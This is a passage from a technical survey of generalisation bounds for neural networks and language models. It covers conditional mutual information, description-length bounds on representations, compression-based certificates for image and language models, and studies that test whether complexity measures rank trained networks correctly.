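This remedy fails if the model stores an exact copy of a training example. A single number from a continuous distribution carries infinitely many bits, even though memorising one example out of 10,000 hardly affects the generalisation gap.

### Guessing which examples trained the model

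Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid the problem by counting at most one bit per example. Imagine $n$ pairs of candidate examples, all drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$. For each pair, a fair coin $J_i$ decides which candidate goes into the training set. An observer sees all $2n$ candidates and the trained model, and tries to guess the coin tosses. The conditional mutual information is what the model reveals about them:

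$$\mathrm{CMI} = I(W; J \mid \text{all } 2n \text{ candidates}).$$

The unused candidates exist only in the proof, so nobody has to collect them.

The mixture inequality explains why CMI can't exceed $n$ bits. Once the candidates are known, there are $2^n$ possible training sets, and the ideal prior is an equal mixture of their posteriors. Each posterior has weight $2^{-n}$, so its divergence from the mixture is at most $n$ bits. Because this prior may depend on the candidates, it can be much closer to the posterior than a prior fixed before any data existed. A model that reveals exactly $k$ of its training examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of $k$ bits.

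With CMI in nats and losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[L_{\mathcal{D}}(W)] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}[L_S(W)] + \frac{3\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}.$$

The right-hand bound is much tighter when the empirical risk is close to zero. Suppose training on just ten of the 10,000 examples would give the same classifier as training on all of them. Its CMI is then at most $10\ln 20{,}000$, or 99 nats, because the choice of examples also carries information. The square-root bound limits the expected gap to 14 percentage points. If the classifier makes no training errors, the right-hand bound limits its expected population risk to 3%.

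The square-root version of the CMI bound can be vacuous, although Lu and colleagues describe CMI bounds as always non-vacuous. When CMI is at its maximum of one bit per example, the bound allows a gap of 118 percentage points, and it falls below 100 only when CMI is under 0.72 bits per example. CMI never exceeds $I(S;W)$, but its bound has a larger constant, so it is tighter than the $I(S;W)$ bound only when CMI is less than a quarter of $I(S;W)$.

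Computing CMI exactly requires considering all $2^n$ ways of choosing a training set. A leave-one-out version uses $n+1$ candidates and omits one at random, which reduces the number of cases to $n+1$. Lu and colleagues show with a simple example that this can make the bound looser. They also connect the constructions by leaving out $m$ candidates, and recover the ordinary mutual-information bound as $m$ tends to infinity.

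### Predictions and losses in place of weights

Two networks can have different weights and still make identical predictions, so the weights may reveal things about the training data that have no effect on the error. The observer in the CMI argument can make do with less:

- the model's predictions on the $2n$ candidates;
- its losses on them;
- the difference between the two losses in each pair.

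The bounds become tighter down the list because each item can be computed from the one before it once the candidates and their labels are known, and processing data can't create information. Lu and colleagues add a binarised loss, which replaces each loss with a random 0 or 1 that has the same average, and describe the resulting bound as exact.

The bound based on the loss difference is more precise, but measuring its information term requires labelled examples that the model wasn't trained on. Suppose a classifier makes no training errors and is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples. In a given pair, the two losses differ with probability $\varepsilon$, and when they do, the candidate with the error must be the unused one. The loss difference therefore reveals exactly $\varepsilon$ bits about the coin toss, the same number as the generalisation gap, so measuring the information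 amounts to measuring the gap itself. The bound also covers only the loss used to compute it, whereas a bound based on the weights covers every loss between 0 and 1. An engineer looking for something to control during training may learn more from a looser bound based on the weights or some intermediate quantity.

### A bound on representations

Many classifiers have an encoder, which turns each input into a representation (a list of numbers), and a decoder, which predicts the label from that representation. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025) bounds the gap between training error and error on new data by the description length of the representations. This length doesn't include the decoder, so a short description limits the gap for any decoder trained on the representations.

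As in the CMI argument, the proof places $n$ unseen examples alongside the $n$ training examples. The prior is a distribution over all $2n$ representations. It may depend on the inputs, the labels and the encoder, but it must be symmetric, meaning that its value doesn't change when two examples with the same label exchange representations. For the mangoes, the prior can use separate distributions for good and bad fruit, but it can't favour the mangoes the shopper has already tasted.

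The description length, MDL, is the expected KL divergence from the true distribution of the $2n$ representations to this prior. Let $\hat L$ be the error rate on the training examples and $\hat L'$ the error rate on the unseen ones. For $n \ge 10$, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_D(\hat L', \hat L)\big] \le \frac{\mathrm{MDL} + \log_2 n}{n} + \text{label-frequency correction},$$

where

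$$h_D(a,b) = 2h\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}\Big) - h(a) - h(b)$$

and $h(a)$ is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. Since $h_D$ is in bits, MDL must be in bits too.

The function $h_D$ determines the rate. When the training error is zero, $h_D(a, 0)$ is at least $a$, so the population risk is at most about MDL$/n$. In general, $h_D(a,b)$ is only guaranteed to be at least $(a-b)^2$, so the bound on the gap between population risk and training error is about $\sqrt{\text{MDL}/n}$. Counting arrangements of the errors shows why. Suppose the classifier makes $k$ errors on the $2n$ examples. Under a symmetric prior, the chance that all $k$ fall among the unseen examples is at most $2^{-k}$. Such an outcome requires about $k$ bits of description length, so $k/n$ can't be much larger than MDL$/n$. If the training examples contain errors as well, a modest imbalance often happens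 by chance, so it requires only about $n$ times the squared gap in bits, up to a factor that depends on the error rate.

The 2023 paper on minimum description length by Sefidgaran and colleagues gave only a square-root bound, $2\sqrt{(2\,\mathrm{MDL} + C + 2)/n}$ for $C$ classes, with MDL in nats. The 2025 paper restates it without the leading 2. For 50,000 training examples, ten classes, no training errors and a description length of 0.02 bits per example, the 2023 bound limits the gap to 33 percentage points, while the MDL$/n$ part of the 2025 bound gives 2%.

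The label-frequency correction reduces the improvement. Exchanges within a class can't match every training example with an unseen one, because the two sets contain slightly different numbers of each class. With ten equally common classes and 50,000 examples in each set, about 0.8% of the examples have no counterpart. The correction matters most when the training error is near zero, which is where the faster rate applies. In the example above, it raises the limit from 2% to roughly 5%, and even with a description length of zero, the bound couldn't rule out a gap of 1.5 points. Sefidgaran and colleagues consider the correction negligible because, on CIFAR10 with 5% training error, it is an order of magnitude smaller than the gap, but the correction is on the scale of $h_D$, not of the gap.

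The printed proof also has a problem in its last step. It applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to $n$ times the difference between $h_D$ and the correction, then relies on the claim that the exponential average under the prior is at most $n$ for every fixed set of labels. This claim fails for two equally common classes, with equal numbers of each in both the training and unseen sets, and a symmetric prior under which exactly half of the predictions in each class are wrong. The two extreme arrangements, with all the errors among the unseen examples or all among the training examples, already contribute about $\pi n$, which exceeds $n$. In this case the shortfall is at most about $\log_2 n$ further bits, which hardly matters for 50,000 examples, though it could be larger with many classes. The theorem averages over labels, so it may still be correct.

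### Two clusters under three priors

A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose an encoder's representations form two equally common clusters, centred at $+4$ and $-4$, and each representation is normally distributed around its cluster's centre with variance 1. The table gives their description length under three priors. The last column doubles the length in bits, because the theorem includes an unseen representation for every training one.

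| Prior | Nats per representation | Bits per representation | Bits per training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) | 8.00 | 11.5 | 23.1 |
| Wide Gaussian (mean 0, variance 17) | 1.42 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Equal mixture of the two clusters | at most 0.69 | at most 1.0 | at most 2.0 |

The standard Gaussian gives a KL divergence of $4^2/2 = 8$ nats because its centre is where there are no representations. Increasing its variance to 17 matches the overall spread, 1 within each cluster plus 16 between them, and reduces the divergence to $\frac12\ln 17$. The mixture reduces it further, to $\ln 2$, because each component has weight one half. The 2025 paper uses the divergence as a training penalty. With a standard Gaussian, this penalty would pull the clusters towards zero, while the mixture would leave them in place.

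However, even the mixture gives no useful guarantee here. The function $h_D$ never exceeds 2, so a bound of 2 bits per training example is vacuous. If one cluster contains all the good mangoes and the other all the bad ones, the prior can use a separate distribution for each label, and the description length drops to zero. If both clusters occur equally often within each class, no symmetric prior does appreciably better than the mixture, because identifying each representation's cluster still takes about one bit. An encoder that separates green mangoes from brown ones within each class would therefore get a vacuous bound, even if the decoder ignored the distinction and classified every mango correctly.

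As in lossy compression, the bound can instead use the description length of a coarser encoder, here one that merges the two clusters within each class, and add the distortion to the limit. This also works for deterministic encoders with continuous representations, for which the ordinary KL divergence can be infinite. With or without lossy compression, the description length includes the representations of unseen examples and depends on their labels, so an engineer can't compute it from the training set alone.

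## How close do the bounds come to real networks and language models?

Most attempts to get useful numbers from the Occam bound for large networks are attempts to find shorter codewords.

### Image networks

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25.6 million weights, and the ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images. Storing each weight in 4 bits takes 80 bits per image. The square-root version of the Occam bound is vacuous unless the network is compressed to below 2.9 bits per image, or 0.14 bits per weight.

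In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) got below the threshold by combining a PAC-Bayes bound with methods for compressing networks. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) restricted training to a small set of directions in weight space, so the codeword only has to record how far the weights moved in each direction.

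Both methods change the network to shorten its codeword, and their guarantees cover only the changed version. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) proposes a bound for the network as trained. Than and Phan divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error a term that depends on how many training images fall into each. For one version of ResNet-50, with a measured error of 23.9%, the bound is between 39.6% and 49.8%, depending on how they draw the regions. They report non-vacuous values for 30 networks with up to 645 million parameters.

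These certificates are not reliable, and the theorem behind them can't be correct as stated. With the simplest choice of regions, the added term is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because it depends only on the images. The theorem allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, so it should also hold for the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels. That network had a training error of 4.8%, so the theorem would guarantee an error of at most about 41% on new images, but the actual error was 99.9%. One step of the proof analyses a fixed model and then averages over models, which appears to ignore the trained model's dependence on its data.

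### Counting tokens instead of documents

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that guesses uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 = 10.8$ nats per token.

The Occam bound is hard to apply to this loss because the loss has no upper limit ($p$ can be arbitrarily close to zero) and the tokens in a document depend on one another. A bound for independent examples would have to treat each document as one example, and a corpus has far fewer documents than tokens.

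Lotfi and colleagues published two papers on language models in 2024. The second, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts tokens as data points. According to Than and Phan, the two papers obtained non-vacuous bounds for models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2 by combining quantisation, fine-tuning and other compression, which sometimes produced poor-quality models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025) then tightened the bound and applied it to models with weights quantised to 4 bits.

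Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate the 2025 theorem. For a model with a codeword of $L$ bits, trained on $D$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$,

$$\text{gap} \le C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt 2)\sqrt C, \qquad C = \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(|K|/\delta)}{D}.$$

Here $C$ is essentially the description length in nats per training token. The term $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies between tokens, and Finzi and colleagues found that it settles to a constant as models grow. $K$ is a finite list of values for a constant in the proof. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, $\ln(|K|/\delta)$ is 11.5 nats, which is negligible when spread over millions of tokens.

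The usual compute-optimal recipe, which gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A code that uses $b$ bits per parameter then has $C = b\ln 2/20$. At one bit per parameter, $C$ is 0.035 and the limit on the gap is $0.375 + 0.263 + 0.186\,\Sigma$ nats. The table gives the same calculation for other code lengths and for a vocabulary of 96 characters.

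| Bits per parameter | Limit on the gap, 50,257 tokens (nats) | Limit on the gap, 96 characters (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 + 0.13Σ | 0.27 + 0.13Σ |
| 1 | 0.64 + 0.19Σ | 0.42 + 0.19Σ |
| 4 | 2.03 + 0.37Σ | 1.16 + 0.37Σ |
| 16 | 7.06 + 0.74Σ | 3.58 + 0.74Σ |

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among. Ignoring $\Sigma$, a gap of 0.64 nats would nearly double the perplexity, and a gap of 2.03 nats would multiply it by 7.6. The 4-bit bound is therefore far from vacuous, but it still allows the model to perform much worse on new text.

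The theorem bounds the risk of a smoothed model, which mixes the original model's predictions with a small uniform probability so that no token has an extremely large loss. The risk is the expected loss when the next token is redrawn from its true distribution, averaged over the contexts in the training data. This penalises a model that has memorised which token followed each context, and it doesn't require tokens to be independent. However, it doesn't measure the expected loss on new documents, whose contexts may be unlike any in the training set.

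### Requential coding

A code that stores every weight gets longer as the number of parameters grows, even if training has barely changed them. Prequential coding, which dates from the 1980s, describes the training run instead. The sender and receiver start from the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of training data using the model's current predictions, both sides train on that batch, and they repeat this with each later batch. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained model. The total code length is the sum of the model's losses on each batch, measured just before training on that batch.

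This code has to reproduce every training example, including details the model learns nothing from. For the per-token bound, $C$ is then the average training loss. If that loss exceeds 1 nat, $C\ln V$ alone is larger than the loss from uniform guessing, so the bound is vacuous. Researchers often subtract the code length of the data under the final model and treat the remainder as the model's size. Finzi and colleagues used this estimate to predict how the gap changes with scale, but the estimate can't support a guarantee because it doesn't correspond to any code that a receiver could decode.

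Qiu and colleagues introduce requential coding, a method that does not encode the exact data. It uses two models, a student and a teacher. The teacher trains on real data, and the code describes only the student.

1. The sender and receiver agree on the student's initial weights, its training rule and the seed of a random-number generator.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate training batches. Both sides can produce the same list, because they have the same student and the same seed.
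3. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate, with a rule that makes the selected batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
4. The sender transmits only the number of the selected candidate.
5. Both sides train the student on that batch and return to the second step.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. If the teacher's distribution is $Q_t$ and the student's is $P_t$, the number takes on average at most

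$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t) + 2\log_2\!\big(1 + \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)\big) + 5.21 \text{ bits},$$

with the divergence measured over the whole batch.

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no tokens. The student assigns "yes" a probability of 1/2, and the teacher assigns it 3/4. Prequential coding takes one bit per token, or 1,000 bits. The KL divergence is 0.19 bits per token, so the requential message takes at most about 209 bits on average, including the overhead. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, each further batch adds only a few bits, however unpredictable its tokens are.

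Nobody could transmit a large model this way, because the sender would have to search through too many candidates. At one bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, a batch of 524,288 tokens takes about 26,000 bits, which means searching through something like $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. This is valid because the Occam bound only requires that a suitable code exist. They also estimate that, for a model with 100 million parameters, the actual length of an ideal version of the code would stay within 1% of the expected length with 99% probability.

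Two refinements shorten the code. The teacher's weights are a moving average over recent training steps, which avoids using bits to make the student follow random fluctuations. The sender also occasionally resets the teacher to a copy of the student and trains it on real data until it matches the old teacher's loss. The new teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's than the old teacher's were.

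### What the shorter codes establish

For models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code. The prequential code was longer than a list of the model's weights at full 32-bit precision.

Qiu and colleagues compare their bound with an idealised form of 4-bit quantisation. They take a normally trained model, count 4 bits per parameter and assume that quantisation does not harm its predictions. This assumption favours quantisation, which does some harm in practice. With 20 tokens per parameter, the requential bound was still lower, and it fell as the models grew. For a character-level model with 247 million parameters trained on web text, the requential bound limited the gap to 0.26 nats. By the formula above, this implies a code of slightly less than half a bit per parameter. The 4-bit code could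 not have given a limit below 1.16 nats.

The 4-bit code does better when a small model trains on a lot of data. With 1.7 million parameters and 2 billion characters, it adds about 0.08 nats to the training loss, apart from the $\Sigma$ term. With 247 million parameters and the same data, it adds 2.4 nats. The requential bound on the total loss instead fell from 1.51 nats for the smaller model to 1.38 for the larger, and the measured test loss also fell.

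Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even when the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold. Ensembles of up to eight models had a similar effect. Larger models learn more from each example, so the student needs less selection to reach the same performance. Part of the saving may come from extra computation, though, because the receiver also has to run the larger model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might compress further with help from a larger one.

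In the compute-optimal experiments, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size, excluding the smallest models. If this continues, $C$ tends to zero and so does the limit on the gap. The extrapolation is based on a fit to five models in each dataset, the largest with about a billion parameters. The limit would also shrink slowly, because the square-root terms dominate when $C$ is small, so halving the limit requires cutting the bits per token to roughly a quarter.

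Another experiment trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was lowest after about one pass through the data, because the complexity penalty then rose faster than the training loss fell. Qiu and colleagues present this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. But the requential codeword can only get longer during training, while the number of distinct tokens stays at 100 million, so the penalty would rise even if further training did no harm. A rising bound also doesn't show that test loss rises at the same point.

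In a more informative check that used artificial data, the code gave short codewords to models trained on random or endlessly repeated text, longer ones to models trained on images and the longest to models trained on natural text. Each model made one pass through 5 billion tokens. Prequential coding gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text. In this comparison, the first code therefore distinguished learnable structure from unpredictability.

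These guarantees all cover the student, which trains on synthetic text, and not the teacher, which trains on real text. In the experiments the student's loss stays close to the teacher's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Qiu and colleagues also note that the code length still includes information the student has since forgotten, and they leave to future work whether the bound can be used to find better training practices.

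### Pooling models that behave alike

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) groups together all versions of a quantised model that have the same loss on every input, and bases the complexity term on the sum of their prior probabilities. If $N$ equally likely versions behave identically, the description is $\log_2 N$ bits shorter than a description of any one of them. The versions may also differ in how precisely the computer stores intermediate results, which a code for the weights would not capture.

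In a toy case, $3\times3$ matrices of binary weights are each run at two levels of precision, which gives 1,024 versions. Specifying one version takes 10 bits. Three of the versions behave identically on all 125 possible inputs, so specifying their shared behaviour takes 8.4 bits. When the weights can take three values, the corresponding figures are 15.3 and 11.9 bits.

Nobody can check a full language model on every possible text, so Eamaz and Soltanalian find versions that agree on one sample and use fresh examples to put an upper limit on how often they disagree elsewhere. That limit adds to the bound, so pooling these versions only helps if the bits it saves lower the bound by more than the limit raises it. Eamaz and Soltanalian report that pooling helps for complete language models, giving non-vacuous bounds that are tighter than those from a lossless code for the weights.

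### Fine-tuning with checkable answers

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model. This base model can serve as a helper string, so the codeword only has to describe the changes to it.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to tasks where a program can check the model's answer, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests. A model usually samples its answers at random, so the reward for a prompt varies between attempts. The proof treats the random numbers used in sampling as a separate input, drawn in advance. Each answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the codebook argument applies to the randomness in both the prompts and the sampling.

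Zhu and colleagues built a training procedure to make the codeword short. They first train a teacher, a version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with a large set of adjustable weights. A student with only 3,984 adjustable numbers then learns from the teacher's token-by-token feedback on the student's own answers. Finally, they round each of these numbers to one of five values. The table shows the resulting codewords. Its last column, calculated from their formula with their settings, gives the most that the student's accuracy on new prompts can, with 95% confidence, fall below its measured accuracy.

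| Task | Training prompts | Codeword (bits) | Largest shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

About 2.2 points in each row come from Zhu and colleagues measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training prompts. In all four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy. Some of this improvement may come from learning the required answer format, since a correct database query scores zero unless the model marks it as its solution.

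The certified student kept between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the teacher itself has no guarantee. The bound influenced the design, because the training method was designed to make it small. Training the same compact student without a teacher gave bounds about 15% lower on average, and an ordinary fine-tuning method gave vacuous bounds.

The guarantee also requires that Qwen3.5-4B was fixed without using the training prompts. These prompts come from public datasets, so some may have been in the base model's training data, which would undermine the claim that the codebook was fixed before the prompts were drawn. When Zhu and colleagues test a student on a different task, they use a bound without the codeword term, because the student was fixed before they drew the test prompts. This is an ordinary held-out test, and with 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, its margin is only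 2.4 points, much smaller than the compression bound's.

### Prompts and comparisons

A prompt can be an even shorter description of a change in behaviour. If the language model stays fixed, searching for a better prompt means choosing from a codebook of texts. Another language model can supply the prior by giving natural-sounding prompts higher probabilities. Akinwande and colleagues (2023) obtained bounds this way that were within a few points of the test error on tasks with thousands of examples.

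Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried it with 150 to 300 online comments, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified as hate speech or not. They made the prior more informative by first telling the language model what the prompt was for. Under this prior, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a codeword of about 25 bits, compared with about 120 bits for a long prompt optimised for accuracy alone.

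The short prompt had a test error of 11.2% and a reported bound of 46.8%, at 90% confidence. The long prompt had a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 163%. Madras and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that optimising the bound finds better prompts. The figure of 46.8% is also doubtful. Their formula gives about 61% with the 160 examples they state for this prompt, and would need about 250 to give 46.8%. The search also tested promising prompts on more examples, whereas the formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

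In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) limit how much information the model takes from the data during training, so they don't have to compress it afterwards. Their method, BBoxER, proposes random changes to a language model and uses the data only to decide which candidate performs better. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, $b$ comparisons can produce at most $2^b$ final models for a given random seed. The list of outcomes is the codeword, and its length doesn't depend on how many weights the method changes.

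The bound then sets a training budget. With $s$ independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, the gap stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$b \le \frac{2s\varepsilon^2 + \ln\delta}{\ln 2} - 1.$$

For 10,000 examples, a tolerance of 10 points and $\delta = 5\%$, this allows 283 comparisons. Labiad and colleagues report that language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters improved on mathematics benchmarks after a few hundred model evaluations. They start from models already trained by gradient-based methods and propose their method as a final adjustment, because this kind of search is too inefficient to train a whole network.

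## Does a smaller bound pick out the better model?

Choosing the trained network with the smaller bound can mean choosing the one with the higher population risk, which will make more mistakes on new data. A bound's slack is the amount by which it exceeds the population risk, and the wrong choice is possible when two networks differ more in slack than in risk. Suppose network A has a population risk of 3.0% and a bound of 3.9%, while network B has a risk of 3.5% and a bound of 3.6%. Both bounds are within a percentage point of the risk, but B, the worse network, has the smaller one. Even a vacuous bound would lead to the right choice if it were smaller for A than for B.

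Most complexity terms bound only the generalisation gap, and a network with a smaller gap can still have a higher risk. The large ranking studies therefore train their networks to the same training loss, so that ranking them by gap is nearly the same as ranking them by risk.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large-scale test. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a network on CIFAR10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few that never reached that level. Repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They then computed over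 40 measures of complexity, some taken from bounds and others from observation.

To score a measure, they used Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Five networks form ten pairs, so a measure that orders eight of them correctly has $\tau = 0.6$. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and guessing averages 0.

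A measure can get a good $\tau$ by tracking only one setting that strongly affects the gap. Depth was such a setting, and a measure that depended only on depth and was otherwise random would have scored 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a second score, $\Psi$, by comparing networks that differed in a single setting and averaging the correlations over the seven settings. The depth measure has a $\Psi$ of only 0.11. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids a single overall correlation for the same reason.

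| Measure | All pairs ($\tau$) | One setting changed at a time ($\Psi$) |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Bound from the spectral norms of the layers | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with 2 points of random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |
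| True gap with 5 points of random noise | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The negative score for distance is a problem for the simplest PAC-Bayes bounds. If the prior adds noise of a fixed size around the starting weights, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance the weights have moved. In this experiment, networks that had moved further tended to have smaller gaps, so such a bound would usually have ranked them in the wrong order.

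The PAC-Bayes measure in the table instead uses the weights' distance from zero and adjusts the noise to each network, choosing the largest noise that keeps the training error at or below 10%. Sharpness is similar but looks for the most damaging change to the weights instead of a random one. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the size of the weights from the sharpness bound and kept only the size of the tolerated change, the ranking was about as good. This suggests that the ranking depends mostly on how much change to the weights each network tolerates.

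The last two rows show roughly how well a small held-out set would rank the networks. At an error rate of 15%, noise of 5 points corresponds to testing on about 50 images, and noise of 2 points to about 320. Over all pairs, the PAC-Bayes measure therefore ranked the networks less well than a test on 50 fresh images would have, and the sharpness measure ranked them slightly better. When only one setting changed at a time, the sharpness measure did about as well as a test on 320 images.

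A stricter test calculated how much each measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are already known. In the least favourable case, the PAC-Bayes measure removed about 2% of the remaining uncertainty and the sharpness measure about 5%. For comparison, the true gap with 2 points of noise added removed 16%.

### Failures that an average hides

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected that a measure can do well on average but always fail for a particular change in configuration (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*). They defined an environment as two configurations that differ in one respect: learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples or dataset. They trained ten networks per configuration, each with its own random seed, which gave 100 pairs per environment. They discarded environments in which the differences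 in the generalisation gap were mostly too small to distinguish from noise, and judged each measure by the environment where it did worst.

The study tested 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons, and every measure had at least one environment in which it was always wrong about whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. Most measures did well when the number of training examples changed, although some norm-based bounds grew with more data while the gap shrank. Changes in depth were harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5. The results for width are less informative, because width hardly affected the gap and only 328 of the 4,000 environments remained after the noise filter.

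Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, but a designer deciding whether to add a layer needs a measure that works for that particular change, and the average doesn't show whether it does. Someone choosing among networks much like those in the study could reasonably rely on the average.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict the generalisation gap even when reducing the measure would not reduce the gap. For example, the risk of a linear classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest possible margin can be bounded by a term proportional to the length of its weight vector. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the bound ten times larger but changes none of the predictions. The length can predict the gap because it is small when the data are easy to separate, but shrinking it after training does not improve performance on new data.

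Later tests have produced both high correlations and reversals. *Flatness After All?* (2025) reports a $\tau$ of 0.84 for a measure that roughly counts the directions in weight space in which the loss curves steeply, and 0.68 for an approximation that takes less compute. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) finds that sharpness correlates negatively with the generalisation gap when fine-tuning uses mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images. A high correlation in one collection of networks is therefore weak evidence of a high correlation in another.

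Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that changing the learning rate or the variant of gradient descent can reverse a measure's trend while barely affecting the network's performance. A PAC-Bayes measure centred on zero was less sensitive to these changes, but it didn't reflect differences in how complex the data were. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on how probable the observed labels are under the prior, captured those differences, but it doesn't use the trained weights, so it can't be used to choose between two trained versions of the same network.

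### How closely CMI estimates follow the gap

CMI bounds depend on how a model behaves on pairs of candidate examples, only one of which it trained on. In *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) estimated how much information a network's predictions on each pair give about which example it trained on. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on between 1,000 and 20,000 CIFAR10 images, and the bound was always about three times the generalisation gap. With 20,000 images, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. The bound was loose, but it still ranked the training-set sizes correctly because its ratio to the gap was nearly constant.

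The bound also gave useful values for a network that learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, even with only 75 training examples. Increasing the network from about 200,000 weights to 3 million made little difference. The bound was less reliable for comparing stages of training. When Harutyunyan and colleagues used a version of gradient descent that adds noise at every step, the bound was large during the early passes through the data, although the gap was tiny. It followed the gap closely only after about 16 passes.

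*A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) repeats these experiments using the information in the losses and tighter formulas. Suppose a network makes no training errors, and its losses on each pair of examples contain 0.05 nats of information about which one it trained on. Four of the paper's formulas then give the following upper bounds on its population risk.

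| Formula | Limit on the population risk |
|---|---|
| Square root | 31.6% |
| Linear | 13.6% |
| Binary KL | 9.8% |
| For zero training error only | 7.2% |

The limits differ more than fourfold, but they all rise as the information increases. All four formulas rank networks in the same order if each network's information is spread evenly over the pairs. A tighter formula then gives a better guarantee but does not improve the choice of model.

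Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, take this further by using only the difference between the two losses in each pair. They prove that this information equals the population risk when there are no training errors (the identity described earlier), so ranking models by it is the same as ranking them by expected test error. They also report that, in general, their bounds follow the generalisation gap well for linear models and neural networks.

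Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to bounds based on the weights in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*. They trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10 for each setting and measured the generalisation gap in capped cross-entropy loss. As the batch size fell, the gap also fell, but Wang and Mao's 2022 bound rose. The new bound moved in the same direction as the gap when either batch size or learning rate changed, and Peng and colleagues describe it as only a few per cent looser than the true gap.

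This agreement is weak evidence for the bound, because the bound includes a penalty that is essentially the gap it is meant to bound. The proof shifts the trained weights to another point and adds a penalty equal to the trained network's gap minus the shifted network's gap. A parameter controls the size of the shift, and the main results set it to $10^9$, which moves each network almost exactly to its starting weights plus the average weight change over all runs. This point doesn't depend on the network's own training data, so its expected gap is zero, which leaves essentially only the trained network's gap in the penalty.

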